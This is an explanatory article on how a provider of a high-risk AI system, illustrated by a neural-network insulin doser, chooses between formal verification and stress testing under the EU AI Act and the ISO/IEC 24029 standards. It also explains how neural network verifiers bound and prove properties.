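# Choosing between formal verification and stress testing for an AI system, and recording why

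## Formal verification, stress testing and the provider's choice

An artificial pancreas automatically doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, whose own pancreas makes little or none. A sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. The controller has to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022). Too much insulin can make the wearer lose consciousness, and too little harms the body over time. Researchers have begun to put neural networks into the controller. In a pilot trial included in the systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Pryor and colleagues replaced one device's dosing algorithm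 with a network that needs 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. Six adults wore the device for a week.

A company that wants to sell a network like this in the European Union has to show that it is robust. The usual definition of robustness comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which defines it as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any ...". The company can gather two kinds of evidence. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually by software, that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. Stress testing means running the system on difficult inputs (corrupted, rare, shifted or adversarial) and measuring how often it fails. Formal verification is possible only if somebody can write the requirement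 as a formula and the software can handle the network. Stress testing works on almost any system, but its results hold only for the inputs tested and what can be statistically inferred from them.

### What the network computes, and on which inputs

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. Suppose the dosing network takes four inputs: the current glucose level, its rate of change, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the carbohydrates in the next meal. Each element in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with those results, and the last layer gives the dose. Real networks for this purpose are not much bigger. *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous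 Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes one by Cappon and colleagues that used ten inputs and three layers between input and output to correct mealtime doses.

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is an exact formula, so it is possible to prove things about it. But no engineer wrote that formula with a reason for each term, so a reviewer who reads it learns almost nothing about how the network will handle an unusual combination of inputs.

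A perturbation is a defined change to an input. For the insulin device, it could be sensor noise of a few mg/dL, or a meal that the wearer enters as 60 grams of carbohydrate when it contains 45. For an image, it could be blur or rotation, and for a text, it could be a typing error. Some perturbations are deliberate, as in an adversarial attack, which is a search for a small input change that makes the network fail.

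The domain of use is the set of inputs and conditions for which the provider intends the system to work. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), the part of the same series on formal methods, requires the domain to be described by clearly defined attributes. The description can be short, as in *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), which verifies a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. Its domain covers patients who are 18 to 89 years old and weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, a white blood cell count of 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, and a drug concentration between zero and a safe maximum at the start of treatment. A patient who weighs 45 kg is outside that domain, so the results established over it do not apply to that patient.

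Providers may still want to know how a system behaves outside its domain. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of the series' third part, which covers statistical methods, distinguishes robustness inside the domain (noise, outliers, rare events) from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser made for the German spoken in Germany but used by an Austrian speaker. Nobody promised that it would work for Austrian speakers, but users should know how badly it performs for them.

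### Local and global robustness

Local robustness is a claim about the neighbourhood of one input. Let x be one set of sensor readings, and let label(x) be the decision that the network gives for it, say "deliver" or "suspend". The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: label(x′) = label(x)

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, often the largest change in any single input. The provider picks ε, ideally based on something physical, such as the error of the glucose sensor. It is usually better to give each input its own margin in its own unit, since a margin of five means something different for mg/dL of glucose than for grams of carbohydrate. If the network outputs a quantity instead of a label, the last part of the formula becomes a limit on the difference between outputs: |dose(x′) − dose(x)| ≤ δ.

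ISO/IEC give the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". The network is locally robust if it keeps that label for every rotation of the photograph within 5 degrees. The guarantee covers only that photograph. If a provider proves local robustness around 10,000 recorded readings, the proofs cover the neighbourhoods of those readings but not the space between them.

A global property holds over the whole domain. No useful classifier can satisfy the formula above for every x at once. If the device must suspend insulin below 70 mg/dL and deliver it above, then readings of 69.9 and 70.1 must get different labels, however close they are. Global properties are therefore usually rules over a region, such as a rule that the dose is zero whenever glucose is below 70, wherever the other three inputs lie in their ranges. Such rules need inputs that mean something on their own, like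 glucose or the distances and speeds in an aircraft collision avoidance system, which is the example ISO/IEC use. A single pixel means nothing on its own, which is one reason engineers who verify image networks mostly settle for local properties.

### Three groups of methods

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 sorts the ways of assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods produce reproducible measurements on specified datasets, such as the number of defective units. Formal methods show whether a property can be proved over the domain of use, for instance that the system always stays within its safety bounds. Empirical methods use trials, observation and expert judgement to assess whether the observed behaviour was satisfactory. Another evaluator may not be able to reproduce an empirical result, because it depends partly on opinion.

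An AI system can be assessed by observation or by proof. ISO and IEC divide observation into statistical and empirical methods, and stress testing covers both as long as the inputs are difficult.

The pilot trial of the 11 Kb network produced both statistical and empirical evidence. The investigators compared the network's doses with those of the old algorithm and found that 99% of them differed by less than 31.7 thousandths of a unit, which is a statistical result. Six people also lived with the device for a week, a field trial that ISO and IEC count as empirical. The investigators found no deviation when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the region where a wrong dose does the most harm. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the network would do with a low reading that was not in the data. Formal verification would check whether the two doses agree for every possible input with glucose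 below 70 mg/dL.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that each of these methods gives only a partial indicator of robustness, and in practice evaluators combine them. Testing is unlikely to cover enough inputs to provide a guarantee, and formal proofs usually need approximations to handle a large network.

### Four properties

A property is a requirement written precisely enough to be true or false of a network. "The device should cope with noisy sensors" is not yet a property. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines four kinds of property and states that the list is not complete.

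Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. For example, the decision to suspend insulin might stay the same when the glucose reading moves by up to 5 mg/dL. Local robustness, in the formula above, is a stability property. ISO and IEC recommend stability for any network that makes decisions, provided that nearby inputs should get the same answer. Stability alone is a poor goal, because a controller that suspends insulin on every input is perfectly stable but would put its wearer in hospital.

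Sensitivity is the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, and a sensitivity property normally sets a threshold for that variation. It suits networks that output a quantity. For example, the property might require that a shift of 5 mg/dL in the reading move the dose by no more than 0.1 units. The note under the definition in the published standard is best ignored because it contradicts the definition, describing a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. The note in the earlier draft of the same part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), correctly describes stability as not responding to noise and sensitivity as responding to information.

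Relevance concerns the order of importance of the inputs. For example, when a network labels a picture "vehicle", the pixels that count most should lie on the vehicle, perhaps on its wheels, and not on the road behind it. Experts can disagree about the right order, and two networks with very different orders may both be acceptable, so ISO/IEC advise evaluators to agree beforehand on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote.

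Reachability concerns what happens over many steps, when the network acts on its surroundings and then reacts to the result. One such property is that if the wearer's glucose is normal at bedtime, the device never brings it below 70 mg/dL during the night. A provider can only state this with a model of the surroundings, in this case the human body.

The vancomycin study shows how much harder it is to prove a property of a whole treatment than of a single output. Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the drug concentration never exceeds the safe maximum, however many doses the patient receives. Neural network verifiers check the relation between one input and one output, and do not model how a body absorbs a drug. The team therefore used a verifier to check a property of one dose: if the current concentration is at or below the maximum, then that concentration plus the peak from the next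 dose is also at or below it. Separately, in a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical argument), they proved that this property keeps the whole treatment safe. Each dose leaves the concentration at or below the maximum, so the condition holds again at the next dose, provided that the interval between doses is long enough for the previous one to peak. The weak point is that the proof is about a model of the body as a single volume of fluid, which the team chose for tractability although more accurate models of vancomycin exist.

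Testers can also examine all four properties, but with less certainty, and the loss of certainty is greatest for reachability. ISO/IEC's part on statistical methods warns that a tester can miss some of the sequences that lead to a bad state, and that the probability of having missed them is difficult to estimate.

### Three outcomes of a formal check

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. ISO/IEC distinguish three results. A proof means that the property holds for every input in the set. A counterexample is a specific input for which the property fails. For example, the network might recommend a small dose when glucose is 68 mg/dL and rising and a large meal is ahead, although the rule requires no dose. Anyone can reproduce the failure by running the network on that input. An inconclusive result means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample,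 perhaps because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse. This is not evidence that the network is unsafe, but a provider may not count it as a pass.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Tests can also find a counterexample, but passing them proves the property only if the tester has tried every input the property covers.

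### Who chooses, and for what

The AI Act is the EU regulation that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. It defines the provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider chooses the methods. Before sale or use, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider's own staff assess some systems, and a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for the task, assesses others. In either case, the assessor is the person who checks the evidence. The assessor did not build the system, or should at least judge it as if they had not, and needs to see why a given method was good enough for a given claim.

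A company cannot make this choice once for all its products, or even once for a single product, because one device can have very different kinds of requirements. Bagheri and colleagues list requirements for an artificial pancreas whose network predicts glucose while a separate algorithm sets the dose. One is that insulin has an inverse effect on blood glucose, so raising the insulin input must never raise the predicted glucose. This requirement covers all inputs, and they checked requirements of this type with formal verification. Another is that the average prediction error stays below a threshold. That average depends on which patients are included, so the provider needs data and a statistical test. The predictions must also be accurate for patients of different ages and sexes, which requires data from each group. Testing whether people can use the device safely at three in the morning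 requires a field trial.

The provider chooses a method for each property separately, because testing alone would leave the insulin rule without a proof, even though the network may be small enough for one, and verification alone would leave the provider without an estimate of the average error. A justification record states which method the provider chose for each property, why, and what it rejected.

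## What EU law and the standards say about choosing a method

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale, but leaves the choice of methods almost entirely to the provider. The terms "formal verification" and "stress testing" do not appear in the Act. The closest it comes to naming a method is in Article 55, which requires adversarial testing for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the most capable models of the kind that power chatbots), but not for a system such as an insulin dosing network.

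The relevant rules for the dosing network are the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these requirements and changed the assessment procedure. It did not change Article 15, on robustness, or Article 9, on risk management and testing.

### An appropriate level of robustness

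Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The text, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal in *Article 15*, sets no figure for any of the three. Under its second paragraph, the Commission is instead to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology authorities and others.

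The fourth paragraph covers robustness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within it or in its surroundings, especially through its interaction with people or other systems. For the insulin device, these include a noisy sensor and a mistyped meal. The provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. For example, a simple rule outside the network could stop insulin whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The provider would then need to show that the rule always overrides the network, which is much easier than proving that the network never recommends insulin at a low reading.

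The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate manipulation. The attacks it requires providers to address, where appropriate, include inputs designed to make a model fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis that tries to connect the Act's terms with those of machine learning research, treats both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. Researchers usually count resistance to adversarial attacks as a form of robustness, whereas the Act puts it in a separate paragraph.

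A proof of local robustness holds whether chance or an attacker changed the input, so the provider can use it for both paragraphs. A test with random noise gives little evidence about attacks, because attackers look for the worst input. Under certain conditions, the amended Act treats a product that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule does not cover robustness, and it would not apply to the insulin device anyway, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

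The phrase "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "appropriate" and, read literally, might oblige a provider to prove whatever can be proved. Article 8 softens this by tying compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Even so, if makers of similar small networks routinely used verifiers, an assessor could reasonably ask why this provider had not. The requirements do not apply yet, so no authority has had to enforce either phrase.

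### Metrics and thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use, and testing is part of it. The tests must ensure that the AI system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements of Section 2, including Article 15. The provider may test at any point during development, but must test before the AI system goes on the market or into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

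Suppose the provider tests whether the network recommends insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The metric is the share of such readings with a dose above zero, and the threshold might be one in 100,000. The provider has to write both down before testing. Otherwise it could look at the results and pick a threshold that the network already meets.

It is less clear how a proof fits into Article 9. If a verifier proves that the dose is zero for every low reading in the domain, the probability of a violation there is zero, which satisfies any threshold. But Article 9 requires testing, which the Act does not define, and an assessor could doubt that running a verifier counts. The Act does not require proofs, but it would be hard to comply without any tests. The safer course is to test every property that can sensibly be tested, and to add proofs where a rare failure would have serious consequences.

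The checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also favors testing. One of its yes-or-no items is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports for difficult or imperfect conditions, which describes stress testing without using the term. The checklist is only one institute's interpretation, but it has no item under robustness for a proof.

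Article 9 also requires the provider to consider risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, as well as from use for the intended purpose. The marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a parent might put a device meant for adults on a small child. A proof over the adult domain does not cover that child, so the provider needs either tests with children's data or a check that stops the device from starting on a child.

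### Who examines the evidence

The route to market and the date from which the requirements apply both depend on the type of system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. Annex I lists EU laws on products that may contain AI. Section A includes the laws on medical devices and toys, and Section B includes those on aircraft and cars.

| Type of system | Conformity assessment | Requirements apply from |
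|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product's own law, widened to include the AI Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |
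| Products under Annex I, Section B | The procedure in the product's own law; the AI Act's requirements take effect through changes to that law | Depends on the product law; 2 August 2028 at the latest for machinery |

The amendment postponed the general starting date, originally 2 August 2026, because standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a company starts selling its insulin device in early 2028 and replaces the dosing network in 2029, the replacement may well count as a significant change.

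Internal control means that the provider assesses itself. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an unofficial copy of the annex, sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2, and checks that its development process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. No outsider sees the evidence before the system is sold. If a provider of recruitment software chose a weak test, nobody outside the company might object until the national market surveillance authority inspected the system years later.

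The other route involves a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the quality management system, keeps it under surveillance, and examines the technical documentation. Point 4 of the annex, which affects the choice of method most directly, allows the notified body to require further evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must itself carry out adequate tests, as appropriate. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its work.

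The notified body gets access to the trained model, including its weights, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for its request. This favours stress testing, because the notified body can repeat a stress test through an interface without seeing the weights. It cannot rerun a verifier that way, since a verifier works on the network's formula. A provider that relies on a proof should therefore offer the weights from the start, or the notified body will have to take the proof on trust or ask for tests instead.

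For biometric systems, the choice of method can determine whether the provider may assess its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a notified body if no harmonised standard exists and no common specification is available, if the provider has applied the standard only in part or not at all, or if common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them. If a standard carries a restriction, the notified body is needed only for the restricted part. A company that replaces a prescribed test with a proof, however good, might therefore lose the option of assessing itself. Providers of other Annex III systems use internal control whether or not they follow a standard.

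### The insulin device under the amended rules

The insulin device's provider follows the EU's medical device law, which requires a notified body to assess devices that measure glucose and dose insulin automatically. That assessment also covers the requirements of Section 2 of the AI Act. The new version of Article 43(3) keeps the notified body's rights to data, further tests and, as a last resort, the model. It adds an assessment of the quality management system and continued surveillance of that system.

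Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may assess the AI requirements too, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, among other things. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment introduced codes that record what each notified body is competent to assess. These distinguish systems that process structured data from those that process signals and audio, text, or images and video, and further codes cover generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. There is no code for formal verification, so a notified body may be fully qualified to assess glucose data without having anyone on its staff who has run a verifier. The provider should ask about this before signing a contract.

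Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Section 2. Robustness is one of these requirements, so manufacturers cannot self-assess if no harmonised standard or common specification covers it.

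The provider should also watch for acts that the Commission must adopt by 2 August 2027. These will specify where the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 may be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical device law may replace part of the AI Act's testing duty.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the intended purpose. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer hold for the new network, and earlier test results may not hold either. If the provider expects to retrain every year, it can describe the retraining in the first assessment, along with the proofs and tests that each new version must pass before release. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article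 43 explicitly states that changes determined in advance and documented in this way are not substantial.

### Harmonised standards and common specifications

Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An assessor who disagrees has to show that the system does not meet them. If a future standard only covers tests for noise and blur, following it creates no presumption about anything else.

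Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider who chooses another method has to show that it meets the Act's requirement without a presumption of conformity, and must describe its solution in the technical documentation. Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate, and no harmonised standard is expected soon. Following common specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider who does not follow them must duly justify that its own technical solution is at least equivalent, which is a heavier burden than for standards.

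In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including robustness, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The robustness standard began as part of a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and by August 2026 it had a separate project, prEN 18229-5. The prefix "pr" marks a draft, which gives no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC must first adopt the standard, and the Commission must then cite it in the Official Journal. Until then, providers can use the drafts only as a hint of what assessors may later expect.

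The amended Article 40 also requires the Commission to request, without undue delay, further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. These documents would suit the maker of an insulin device better than a general robustness standard, but CEN and CENELEC are supposed to base them on the harmonised standards, which they will have to finish first.

ISO and IEC prepared Part 2 of their series on neural network robustness together with the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, but that does not make it a harmonised standard. A provider can cite it only as evidence of good practice.

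### Formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The published ISO/IEC standard covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. These include solvers (programs that search for values satisfying a set of constraints), abstract interpretation (which computes bounds on all possible outputs at once) and model checking (which explores the states a system can reach). The standard helps a provider choose between formal methods, but it does not cover when to use a proof and when to use a test.

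Some of its conditions still help with that decision. One is that the provider must know the right answer. For stability, ISO/IEC require information about the expected output, from the developer or another source such as a simulation. The maker of the insulin device knows that the dose should be zero at 60 mg/dL. But doctors may reasonably disagree about the dose for a reading of 140 before a meal of 40 grams, and a proof that the output stays close to a wrong value is of little use. Comparing the device's doses with doctors' decisions on recorded cases would be more useful there.

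Another condition is that the system behaves regularly. Except for comparing networks, ISO/IEC advise against using a stability property for a chaotic system, in which tiny changes in the input should lead to very different answers.

A stability property can be posed as a closed question, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the largest stable domain is. The open question is useful during development, when the provider wants to know how much noise the network can tolerate. A closed question is better for the conformity assessment, because the answer is a pass or a fail against a limit that the provider set beforehand. If the provider instead computes the largest stable margin and then makes it the requirement, the proof will always succeed.

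The standard requires a stability criterion to establish that the property holds within a specific domain, not just on a set of examples or on the training or validation data. ISO/IEC acknowledge, however, that evaluators more commonly verify local properties, because these are easier to specify. For a network with four inputs, the provider can cover the whole domain by dividing it into small boxes and proving the property for each. This is infeasible for an image network, so the provider should state openly that the proof covers only neighbourhoods around particular images.

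For each criterion, the provider must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. If it uses the results to compare networks, they must all perform the same task over the same domain with the same objective. For example, proving that a network is stable under noise of 2 mg/dL does not show that it is better than one proved stable under noise of 5 mg/dL on fewer patients.

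ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can have trouble scaling, but maintain that they apply to all types of neural networks. This is true in the sense that anyone can start a verifier on any network, but on a large one the result may well be inconclusive.

### Statistical methods in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO and IEC circulated a draft of Part 3 for comment, dated 8 December 2025, with a warning that it was not an International Standard and could change without notice. A provider who wants to rely on it should first check for a final version, because clause numbers and requirements may differ.

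The draft would require an organisation to document the intended domain of use and its relevant attributes, and to state whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside that domain. The organisation would also have to specify how the system should behave under perturbation if the chosen method needs such a specification. Formal methods always need one, but statistical methods sometimes don't, because the expected behaviour can be implicit in the test data. For example, if recordings with street noise are each paired with the correct transcript, the pairing already implies that the noise should not change the transcript.

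The rule on thresholds is close to Article 9. The organisation would have to define them at the start of the project and justify them in the documentation. If it could not, it would have to set them during development, in the light of the system's baseline performance. The draft allows several kinds of threshold:

- a limit on the drop in performance between normal and perturbed conditions;
- a limit on the share of tests that fail, such as sentences whose label changes after a typing error;
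- a limit on the estimated probability that the network violates the property.

A network can meet one of these limits and fail another. For example, if sensor noise raises the network's average dosing error only slightly, it passes on the first limit, but it might still give a dangerous dose to one wearer in a thousand and fail on the third. The draft tells organisations to consider the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice, but does not suggest any numbers.

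The draft is more specific about how to run the tests. Where possible, the tester would have to measure each perturbation separately and then in meaningful combinations. For example, a glucose sensor is often least accurate when glucose changes quickly after a meal, so testing noise and meals only separately could miss the worst case. The test data should be independent of the training data in both content and origin. An organisation that breaks down the results by region of the domain would have to justify the breakdown, so that it cannot hide poor results in one region by merging it with better ones.

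Under the draft, evaluators should use two measures to compare models and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". One estimates the smallest perturbation that would change the network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the network's outputs curve. Providers should take particular care with the first, because readers of a justification record could easily mistake its result for a guarantee. The result looks like the margin that a verifier proves, for example "no change of decision within 4 mg/dL", but it is only an estimate and may be too high.

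Some other parts of the draft are less convincing. It states that methods which estimate the probability of a violation can explore the entire input space. Sampling can reach any part of that space but cannot cover all of it, and the draft acknowledges that these methods are not sound. The draft also treats low entropy, meaning that the network spreads little of its probability over alternative answers, as a sign of robustness. But networks are often confident and wrong, especially under attack, so the provider should not use low entropy as the only evidence for a safety property.

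The draft would extend assessment beyond the sale. Engineers often store the weights with fewer digits so that the network fits on a small device, which can change its outputs. ISO/IEC recommend checking statistically that the network still meets the thresholds after this conversion. Once the system is in use, the organisation would have to collect representative data regularly and test against the same thresholds, more often for high-risk applications. A proof does not need repeating unless the weights change, but it cannot show whether wearers have started using the device in ways the provider did not expect.

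### What is left to the provider

The provider has to decide which requirements to turn into properties. Neither the Act nor the ISO/IEC standards contain such a list for insulin devices, and a requirement that nobody writes down won't be proved or tested. The provider also sets the domain, the size of each perturbation and the threshold. These choices can matter more than the method. A proof for a sensor error of 1 mg/dL is less useful than a test at 10 mg/dL if real sensors are often wrong by 10 mg/dL.

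No rule requires the provider to attempt a proof when choosing a method for each property, or to explain why a verifier failed, although general documentation duties may lead an assessor to ask. Critics find general standards too vague to settle such questions, and national guidance, such as the Spanish regulator's guide, fills only some of the gaps.

Providers that deal with a notified body should discuss the properties and thresholds with it before training begins, while they can still choose a smaller network that a verifier can handle or collect the data that the tests will need. The notified body can demand further tests once the network is finished, when changes are expensive. Providers under internal control have no notified body to consult, and should ask a colleague from outside the development team to challenge the plan.

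## What a formal proof establishes

A verifier has to reach a conclusion about infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of calculation. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the main ways of doing this. Suppose an insulin device has two glucose sensors, and a small network scores how well they agree. The inputs x1 and x2 are the two readings, on a scale where both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each hidden unit, an element between input and output, replaces a negative sum with zero, a rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit):

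h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = 1 − h1 − h2

The provider wants to prove that the score y is at least 0.7 for every pair of readings in this range. A person can work this out by hand. When the readings are equal, the score is 1. When they differ, one unit outputs the gap and the other outputs zero, so the score is 1 minus the gap. The gap is at most 0.2, so the score never drops below 0.8 and the property holds.

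It quickly becomes hard to understand real networks by reading their weights. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks with the same structure, each with two inputs and three hidden units. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and outputs 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9 but 3.049 for 3 and 2. It is hard to tell from the weights what the second network computes, so a verifier needs a procedure that works for any weights.

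### Boxes and tighter shapes

One approach, abstract interpretation, passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the verifier encloses them in a simpler shape. The simplest is a box, which records only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value.

In the sensor network, x1 − x2 is lowest at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and highest at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After the ReLU rule, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.2, so the box calculation gives y ≥ 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This bound is correct but inconclusive, because y could still fall below 0.7 without violating it. The box calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, but a score of 0.6 would require x1 to exceed x2 by 0.2 while x2 exceeds x1 by 0.2, which is impossible.

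Other shapes keep that connection. Let d = x1 − x2. When d is between −0.2 and 0.2, h1 = ReLU(d) is at most 0.1 + d/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends of the range. Likewise, h2 = ReLU(−d) is at most 0.1 − d/2. Adding the two bounds cancels d, so h1 + h2 ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.8, which proves the property in one pass through the network.

This technique is linear bound propagation. Zonotopes, which are roughly boxes with slanted sides, track the same kind of dependence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes thirteen tools, most of which use one or both methods.

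The lines also lose some precision. At d = 0, the line allows h1 to be 0.1, although its true value is 0. This doesn't affect the result here because the lowest score occurs at the ends of the range, where the line is exact. But in a network with many layers, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before, and the final bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

### Constraint solvers

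A verifier can also search for a violation instead of enclosing the outputs. It writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the condition y < 0.7 and passes everything to a constraint solver. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

The difficulty lies in the ReLU units, because each can behave in two ways. An active unit passes its value on, and an inactive unit outputs zero. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines yes-or-no choices with arithmetic, can try every combination. The sensor network has four:

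- h1 active and h2 inactive, so x1 ≥ x2 and y = 1 − (x1 − x2), which is at least 0.8;
- h1 inactive and h2 active, so x2 ≥ x1 and y = 1 − (x2 − x1), which is also at least 0.8;
- both active, which requires x1 = x2, so y = 1;
- both inactive, which also requires x1 = x2, so y = 1.

None of them allows y < 0.7.

A network with n ReLU units can have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The method extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a guess and repairs the violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex also lets the guess break the ReLU rule temporarily, and only occasionally splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. In the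 experiments, the search could ignore many of the units. The team proved, for example, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable z that can only be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the encoding, which for the unit h1 is:

x1 − x2 = h1 − s, with h1 ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 0.2 × (1 − z) and s ≤ 0.2 × z

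If z is 0, then s is 0 and h1 equals x1 − x2, so the unit is active. If z is 1, then h1 is 0 and s equals x2 − x1. The solver depends on bounds such as the two limits of 0.2, which come from the box calculation. Abstract interpretation can supply these bounds, and tighter ones usually leave the solver less to search. A mixed-integer solver can also minimise y directly. Here it would return 0.8, showing the provider that the property holds with a margin of 0.1.

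### Branch and bound

Most of the strongest verifiers combine bounds with case-splitting. They start with bounds that are quick to compute, and if these do not settle the property, they split the problem into parts and compute new bounds for each part. In the sensor network, the verifier can split on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is zero and h1 lies between 0 and 0.2, so y ≥ 0.8. By symmetry, the same bound holds if x2 ≥ x1. Plain boxes, which gave a lower bound of only 0.6 before the split, now prove the property.

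A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it halves the range of x1 at 0.5, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.1 in the lower half, so h1 ≤ 0.1, h2 ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.7. The upper half gives the same result, so the proof succeeds with no margin. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because halving every range once for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a French verifier in the competition, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLU units of larger ones.

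A verifier can disprove a false property by finding a counterexample. Suppose the provider had required y ≥ 0.85. Both branches give a bound of 0.8, which is inconclusive, but the verifier can run the network on individual inputs. The input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4 gives a score of 0.8, so it is a counterexample. Many tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, runs an adversarial attack first and then tries linear bounds. If these are too loose, it stops and returns "unknown".

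### Soundness and completeness

The box calculation is sound because every shape it uses encloses all the values the units can take. Its bound of 0.6 is weak, but no pair of readings gives a lower score. A tester who runs the network on 1,000 random pairs gets an estimate at or above the true minimum. The lowest score in the sample might be 0.81, but a claim that y never falls below 0.81 would be false.

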